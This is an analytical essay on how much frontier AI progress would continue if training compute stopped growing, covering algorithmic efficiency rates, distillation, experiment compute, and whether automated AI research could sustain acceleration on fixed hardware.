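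Recent forecasts mostly show compute growth slowing rather than stopping. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects growth in training compute to fall from 4.5× a year to 1.55× between 2028 and 2031. The AI 2027 group's later model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), projects slower growth in compute and research staff than its predecessor did. This change alone delays the forecast date for fully automated coding by about a year.

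*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the group had not revised its compute projections by August 2026, though one author had become more optimistic about data centre investment. The group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any limits governments might set.

### How much of the earlier pace survives

If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency at the frontier improves by a factor of s, effective compute grows by gs, or log g + log s orders of magnitude (OOM). When the largest run stops growing, only log s remains. The share of the earlier pace that survives is therefore

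surviving share = log s / (log s + log g)

The table assumes compute had been growing 5× a year. The last column shows what happens if growth slows to 1.55× a year, as Lifland expects, instead of stopping.

| Efficiency gain per year (s) | Pace that survives if compute is flat | Pace that survives if compute grows 1.55× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30% | 49% |
| 3× | 41% | 57% |
| 10× | 59% | 70% |
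| 20× | 65% | 75% |
| 50× | 71% | 79% |

If compute stopped growing, progress would slow by 19% even if efficiency improved 1,000× a year. A projection in which the leaders' progress does not slow must therefore contain a mistake.

The surviving share also depends on how fast compute was growing before. Across most state-of-the-art models in the years after GPT-4, recorded compute grew no more than about 1.55× a year. If that was the true rate, 71% of the pace would survive at s = 3, because less of the leaders' progress would have come from compute.

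By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* warns that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth slows. Its figures of a 5,000-fold rise in compute and a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress imply a surviving share of only 19%. With the lower estimates of GPT-4.5's compute, the share is 23% to 30%.

All these percentages assume that s stays the same after compute stops growing, although finding better methods takes compute too.

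### A step worth three orders of magnitude

Suppose a forecaster believes that efficiency improves 3× a year and estimates that a new capability needs 3 OOM more effective compute than today's best model has. While compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows by 1.18 OOM a year, and reaching the capability takes 2.6 years. If the largest run stays constant, effective compute grows by only 0.48 OOM a year, and reaching the capability takes 6.3 years.

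MIRI estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 20× a year. This rate measures only catch-up, and the leader has no stronger model to learn from. If the forecaster uses it for the plateau anyway, efficiency seems to supply 1.30 OOM a year. The step then takes 2.3 years, slightly less than it took while compute was growing, so the plateau appears to cause no delay.

If total yearly compute stays constant but the largest run can grow, the developer in the earlier example can raise that run's share of the total from 10% to 50%, a gain of 0.7 OOM. Efficiency gains of 3× a year would then take 4.8 years to provide the remaining 2.3 OOM.

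A forecaster can also exclude too many gains as catch-up. If efficiency at the frontier improves 10× a year, gaining 3 OOM takes 3 years. Someone who used 3× because the higher estimates include distillation and better data would expect it to take more than 6 years. But leaders can make many of the data gains without a stronger model, so those gains belong in the frontier estimate.

Based on Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, excluding gains from better data from the projection would double the projected time to reach any given level. Some of these gains may be smaller in large models, which would justify reducing them in the projection but not omitting them.

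### Why capability per OOM depends on the efficiency rate

The 3-year answer also has a problem if the forecaster got the 3 OOM requirement from past trends. The step is a rise in capability, and the forecaster had to make an assumption about s to convert it into orders of magnitude.

Leading models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If s was 3, effective compute grew by 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, so each OOM added 12.8 points. At that rate, three OOM add 38 points, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If s was 10, effective compute grew by 1.70 OOM a year, so each OOM added only 8.8 points, and a 38-point gain takes 4.3 OOM.

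| Efficiency gain per year | ECI points per OOM | ECI points per year if compute is flat | Time for the 38-point step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 8.8 | 8.8 | 4.3 years |
| 20× | 7.5 | 9.8 | 3.9 years |

Without this correction, a rate of 20× would produce 16.6 points a year under flat compute, more than the 15 points a year that the leaders gained while compute was growing. The corrected projection shows a real slowdown even when it mistakenly uses a catch-up rate, but that mistake still shortens the step by more than two years compared with a rate of 3×.

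The AI Futures group builds this correction into its model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* assumes that ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, with the line set so that today's effective compute corresponds to an ECI of 161 and its current growth to 15 points a year. Assuming faster efficiency growth therefore gives fewer points per OOM of effective compute. The group also warns that it is becoming harder to justify treating training compute as the only determinant of capability.

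The 3-year answer is right only if other evidence shows that the step takes 3 OOM. Comparisons within a model family can provide such evidence, because the calculation doesn't use s. The Llama families average about 9 ECI points per OOM, which fits the 10× row best. But the families differ so much that this average only weakly supports 10×.

### What the rates in timeline models measure

Older forecasts used fairly low rates. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts from 0.4 OOM (2.5×) a year, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for image recognition. It then multiplies that rate by a factor, partly based on an internal poll, to allow for differences between image recognition and more general AI.

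Several analyses of whether AI could accelerate its own development used Ho and colleagues' estimate that language model training becomes 3× more efficient each year. That estimate probably includes little distillation, but it leaves out post-training. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. Epoch AI cites an argument that this may have been over a decade too late because the forecast underestimated efficiency gains.

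Lifland wanted a frontier rate, so argued for excluding distillation. A calculation from prices shows how much difference this can make. The price of using a model of a given capability had been falling by about 40× a year. If price is proportional to the number of parameters, and developers scale training text in proportion to parameters, the training compute needed for that capability falls by the square of 40, or 1,600× a year. Lifland rejected this figure as far too high because most of the fall in price came from distillation, training small models on extra text, and tuning to benchmarks.

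Lifland's own estimate combines two kinds of measurement. At fixed performance, the compute needed usually fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 a year on general tests and by more than 10 in mathematics and coding. At fixed compute, Alibaba's Qwen models improved as much as if their compute had grown about 4× a year. The second measurement resembles a frontier rate, but Alibaba was behind the frontier and could have learned from stronger models. Lifland found no mention of distillation in the papers on these Qwen models, but couldn't rule it out.

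Lifland settled on 4× a year, then raised it to 6.3× to allow for methods that save more compute in larger runs. The size of this adjustment is a guess, and part of it would disappear if the largest run stopped growing, because the advantage of these methods increases only while runs get larger.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar point about the experiments by Gundlach's team. If compute had been growing 4.5× a year before going flat, progress would continue at 55% of its earlier pace if Lifland's full 6.3× continued, and at 41% if only the 4× did.

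Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guesses that training efficiency improves 10× a year. This guess is mainly about catch-up gains, and the evidence behind it includes MIRI's estimate. Ho also applies the rate to the frontier when discussing how fast automated research could advance AI. Several central estimates for the frontier are lower, at about 3× to 6× a year. Ho's interval of 2× to 50× implies a surviving share of 30% to 71%.

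Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 OOM after AI fully automates AI research. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about 10× a year. That rate includes growth in training compute, while Ho's 10× a year is for efficiency alone. If Ho's rate is right and training compute grew 5× a year, effective compute grew by 1.7 OOM a year, and 6 to 16 OOM would equal only 3.5 to 9.4 years of progress at the recent pace.

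The AI Futures model forecasts the leading developer's progress by multiplying training compute by software efficiency, so it needs the rate at which efficiency grows at the frontier. In most of its simulations, more than half the progress towards human-level AI comes from software. The efficiency growth rate in 2024 is one of the settings that strongly affect how fast AI advances after it automates coding. The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks this may be too optimistic where synthetic data is hard to rely on.

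Even if the recent frontier rate is measured accurately, it could overstate progress after compute stops growing. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that progress sped up after 2024 because companies rapidly increased reinforcement learning from a small base. A comment on the post quotes an October 2025 estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that compute for this training had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. If this growth goes unrecorded, it can look like an efficiency gain, but it would have to stop when total training compute stopped growing.

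### Gains from teaching a successor

A leader can distil its current best model into the next one and continue training from there. This lets it reuse compute from earlier runs, even if its largest run stays the same size. A simple calculation shows that the benefit is limited.

Let C be the constant compute of each run and E the effective compute behind the current best model. Suppose that copying a model takes a tenth of its effective compute, and that further training adds fully to what the new model has inherited. With no other improvements, the next model has

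E_next = E + (C − 0.1E) = C + 0.9E

The first model has C, the second 1.9C and the third 2.7C. After five new generations, the leader has 4.7C. It can never pass 10C, because copying a model at that level would use all of a run's compute.

The six runs used 6C of compute in total, so a single run with that much compute would have produced a better model than the 4.7C one. The leader gains because its accumulated compute keeps growing.

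The benefit is smaller still when other improvements continue. If they make each run three times as effective as the last, the previous model's capability is a smaller fraction of the next run's. Copying then raises the leader's effective compute by at most 1.43× in total, no matter how many generations follow. With one generation a year, this shortens the 3 OOM step from 6.3 years to about 6.0. This estimate is generous because the student's size and the supply of good text both limit what further training can add.

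The leader gains more when automatic checks on the teacher's answers let the successor learn to do things the teacher could not do reliably. A frontier rate should include those gains, as long as it also counts the compute used to generate and check the answers.

Distillation can also help by reducing the compute needed to serve customers, though only if flat compute means that yearly compute use stays constant. In the earlier example, moving most customer requests to a smaller model freed 24% of a company's compute. If the company's largest training run had been taking 10% of the total, it could now take 34%. This 3.4-fold increase can happen only once, but it equals about 13 months of efficiency gains at 3× a year.

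## When finding better methods itself takes compute

Researchers find better training methods largely by training models to see what works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a developer's yearly compute stops growing, its experiments eventually stop growing too, and the efficiency rate may fall. A projection with a constant efficiency rate assumes instead that researchers would find better methods just as quickly on a fixed supply of chips.

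### Why slower compute growth slows efficiency

Whitfill and colleagues, whose 3.5× a year is one of the estimates for the frontier, built this dependence into a model of METR's time horizon. Let Y be the horizon, C training compute, E the compute used for experiments and A the efficiency multiplier. The model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

In the first, the horizon depends only on effective compute. The second is a standard economic model of research. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, so that with λ = 1, twice the experiment compute brings twice the progress. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

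growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If λ and β are both 1 and efficiency has doubled, the developer needs twice as much experiment compute to get the same percentage improvement as before. Efficiency can grow steadily only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Suppose also that a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ%. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

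growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute, measured in orders of magnitude per year, therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute growth slowed from 4× to 2× a year, a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14 months.

The team's comparisons within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families support a constant γ, but they can't test the research equation because a developer uses the same methods throughout a family.

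The model also leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Under the same estimates, if compute had been growing 4× a year and then stopped growing while staff kept growing 1.6× a year, the horizon would eventually grow at about 14% of its earlier pace. If the end of compute growth had no effect on research, the figure would be 35%.

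### Delays under OpenAI's compute plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the proportional rule to OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would stay at the last projected year's rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

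A horizon of one month at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

These delays assume that γ stays constant. If extra compute helps larger models less, for which there is weak evidence, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. OpenAI's plans may also have changed since September 2025, so the dates mainly illustrate how much a slowdown could matter.

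### Constant experiment compute

Under the proportional rule, a plateau would stop progress completely. That is the long-run result, and the research equation also shows what happens on the way there. If experiment compute stays constant and efficiency starts out improving 3× a year, then after t years

A = (1 + βt ln 3)^(1/β)

with A counted from 1 at the start of the plateau. As β approaches zero, this becomes the familiar 3^t. The values of β in the table are invented.

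| β | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years | Yearly rate by then | Time to a 10× gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 27× | 3× | 2.1 years |
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 7× | 1.5× | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 2.1× | 4.3× | 1.3× | 8.2 years |

The difference grows with the size of the step. The step of three orders of magnitude that took 6.3 years at a constant 3× a year would take 56 years with β = 0.5 and more than 900 years with β = 1.

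Past growth gives some idea of β. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of about 0.95 for the ratio λ/β at OpenAI. If λ is 1, β is slightly above 1, and if λ is 0.5, β is slightly above 0.5. A β of zero is hard to reconcile with past growth unless experiments hardly matter, because with β at zero, efficiency growth should have kept accelerating as experiment compute multiplied.

Using a catch-up rate in this equation overstates the starting rate and understates how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose λ is 1 and compute had been growing 4× a year. If efficiency had been improving 3× a year, β is 1.26, and three years of constant experiment compute bring a 3.7× efficiency gain. If efficiency had been improving 20× a year, β is 0.46 and the gain over the same period is 35×.

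The AI Futures model, which also includes human and AI researchers, gives a large slowdown too. With one author's settings, stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039, so the remaining work takes four times as long. The result depends heavily on when the growth stops.

### A tenfold cut in research compute

A 2026 simulation with a modified version of the AI Futures model compares a company whose research compute stays at its current level with one that loses nine-tenths of its research compute and stays there. Research compute here includes final training runs, experiments and automated researchers, and the second company cuts all three equally. In the simulation, the second company progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

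The simulation changes how the model counts effective compute, because a new method raises the efficiency only of compute that a developer spends after discovering it. Many forecasts instead multiply all the training compute used so far by today's efficiency, as if new methods also improved past training runs.

Suppose a developer has used 10²⁷ FLOP for training and then finds a method that doubles efficiency. The usual calculation immediately doubles its effective compute to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the method improves only new training, a developer that uses another 10²⁷ FLOP over the next year reaches 3 × 10²⁷. A developer that has only 10²⁶ FLOP to use that year reaches 1.2 × 10²⁷, so it gains little from the discovery until it has trained for much longer.

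Right after the cut, progress slows tenfold because each month of training adds a tenth as much. It then partly recovers as new methods make later training add more relative to what the company already has. The slowdown stays close to tenfold if research brings very low returns, but shrinks to the size of the fall in research effort if returns are high.

The result depends most on the current rate of efficiency gains, which is uncertain, and on how much research depends on experiment compute. The estimate for the second comes from a poll of AI researchers. The simulation also treats all training as one continuous run. In practice, some improvements require a developer to restart training from scratch, which takes longer with less compute, so a real cut in compute could slow progress somewhat more than simulated.

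### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Researchers with too few chips can design experiments more carefully and drop weak ideas sooner. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but when it is near zero, they add almost nothing without more experiments.

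Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If developers respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, compute and labour can probably replace each other.

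Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58. In their second model, the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of a leading language model, so each experiment needs more compute as leading models grow. The estimate then falls to −0.10. The economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data aren't sufficient to determine which model is right. They cover only 27 combinations of company and year, and Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs.

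In the second model, if training and research compute both stop growing, a developer can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu assume a fixed ratio between the two kinds of compute, which means that number didn't grow in the past either, yet efficiency improved. If so, a plateau would slow efficiency gains less than the table suggests, even though extra researchers couldn't replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute rises with the size of training runs.

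### How much compute an innovation takes

Many important methods came from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation faster.

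Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 methods would have been possible even if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips, or more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes from this that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The conclusion is too strong because the estimates cover only published successes. They leave out failed experiments, post-training, whatever closed laboratories discovered, and most of the later, larger-scale tests that developers use to decide whether to risk a leading model's budget on a new method. Epoch AI points out that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, so having the idea earlier would not have been enough.

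Among innovations that took significant compute to develop, the compute used grew about 2.5× a year. If that growth reflects real need, a fixed compute budget supports fewer innovations each year. But researchers also tend to use whatever chips they have, and Barnett finds that experiments used more FLOP where more hardware was available.

A reader commenting on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes the opposite case. Retraining old and new designs shows how much compute the new ones save, but not whether anyone would have found them without cheap chips. The commenter argues that if computers had stayed at their 2011 level, researchers would have done less trial and error, and others would have ignored results from tiny tests. Another reader replies that research needs many small runs rather than one large one. The reply carries more weight if compute plateaus,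 because developers would keep their current chips, which are vastly more powerful than those of 2011.

### What scarcity does to research

Researchers may also change which kinds of methods they look for. While compute is growing quickly, a method that helps only in larger runs is valuable because those runs are coming soon. Once the largest run stops growing, researchers have more reason to look for methods that work at its current size.

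Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters. Suppose capability is

min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so with training compute fixed, capability can never exceed T². If past improvements were of this kind, automated research on fixed compute would soon stall. But developers may have found such methods precisely because they were scaling up, and a long plateau could push them towards a different kind. Barnett expects similar changes, with smaller tests and earlier decisions to abandon weak ideas.

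Chinese laboratories offer some evidence that scarce compute doesn't prevent useful discoveries, since export controls have left many of them short of chips. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, although developers tend to cite their own work, which probably inflates the count. Moonshot, which had far less compute than the leaders, claimed a 2.5× gain with Kimi K3.

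These laboratories are much weaker evidence of how a leader would fare with constant compute, because they could learn from the leaders' methods and models. Also, their compute was scarce but not necessarily constant.

A shortage of compute hasn't made experiments unnecessary either. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than final training runs, as OpenAI does. If careful thought could easily replace experiments, the companies with the fewest chips would have the strongest reason to run fewer of them.

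### Automated research on constant compute

AI systems could supply far more research labour than a company can hire, even if its chips stay the same. Suppose they do all the research, and that every efficiency gain lets the company run proportionally more of them. If labour can fully replace experiments, A takes the place of E in the research equation:

growth of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress then speeds up by itself if λ/β is above 1. Forethought calls this ratio the returns to software research. The value of 0.95 for OpenAI is just below 1, but it is too uncertain to rule out either outcome.

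Progress could be fast for a while even with lower returns, because full automation would suddenly increase research labour. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which returns of 0.7 still give 3.5 years of progress in the first year, with no growth in compute. This is a second-hand account of one model, run with settings its author chose, so it shows only that a temporary surge doesn't require a runaway process.

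Both arguments weaken if experiments are the bottleneck. Tadepalli addresses only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves the other uses of compute to future research. Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total compute stayed constant, such growth would eventually take chips away from experiments.

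Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly AI already feeds back into AI research. In their calculation, efficiency and research effort have both grown 3× a year, so 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency, which adds 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An extra point therefore leads to at least one more only if it raises research effort by at least about 15%. Above that threshold, progress would accelerate even if compute and human staff stayed constant.

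Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional ECI point raises productivity by at most about 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold increase in productivity from a recent Claude model, over a period in which Claude gained 16 ECI points, which works out to about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The fourfold figure is probably too high because it is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

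With Epoch AI's efficiency rate of 10× a year and nothing else changed, the threshold falls to 7% and the conclusion reverses. But their slope of 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute is probably too high, because it comes from comparing models from different dates. The last three rows of the table instead use the slopes from the earlier flat-compute projections, which fall as the assumed efficiency rate rises.

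| Efficiency gain per year | ECI points per tenfold compute | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3×, as in the paper | 15 | 15% |
| 10×, slope unchanged | 15 | 7% |
| 3× | 12.8 | 18% |
| 10× | 8.8 | 12% |
| 20× | 7.5 | 11% |

With consistent figures, the threshold stays above 9% at every rate, so the conclusion holds. But the margin is small at the higher rates, and the 9% is an average since early 2025, so the latest models may contribute more. In a July note for METR (2026), two members of the team describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

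Feedback below the threshold would still make a plateau less severe. With feedback of 9% and a threshold of 15%, each ECI point leads to about 0.6 of another, which has the same effect in the research equation as reducing β by 60%. If β is 1, three years of constant experiment compute would then bring an efficiency gain of 8.2× instead of 4.3×, still far below the 27× that a constant rate of improvement would give.

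Current AI agents may not be able to sustain even that contribution. Cunningham and colleagues describe METR's tests of AI agents on the nanoGPT speedrun. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to human work fell much more slowly. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a similar pattern in general, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents and compute.

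AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. If two parts each account for half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls by only about half. Progress would be fast at first and then stall until somebody improved the other part.

Data could be an exception to the compute bottleneck. Epoch AI suggests that automated researchers might make rapid progress by building better reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and automatic checks that models train on. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI could help design these environments, and that developers are only beginning to learn how to build them well. Such gains could advance the frontier without a larger training run, but nobody has measured how much compute the experiments needed to find them would take.
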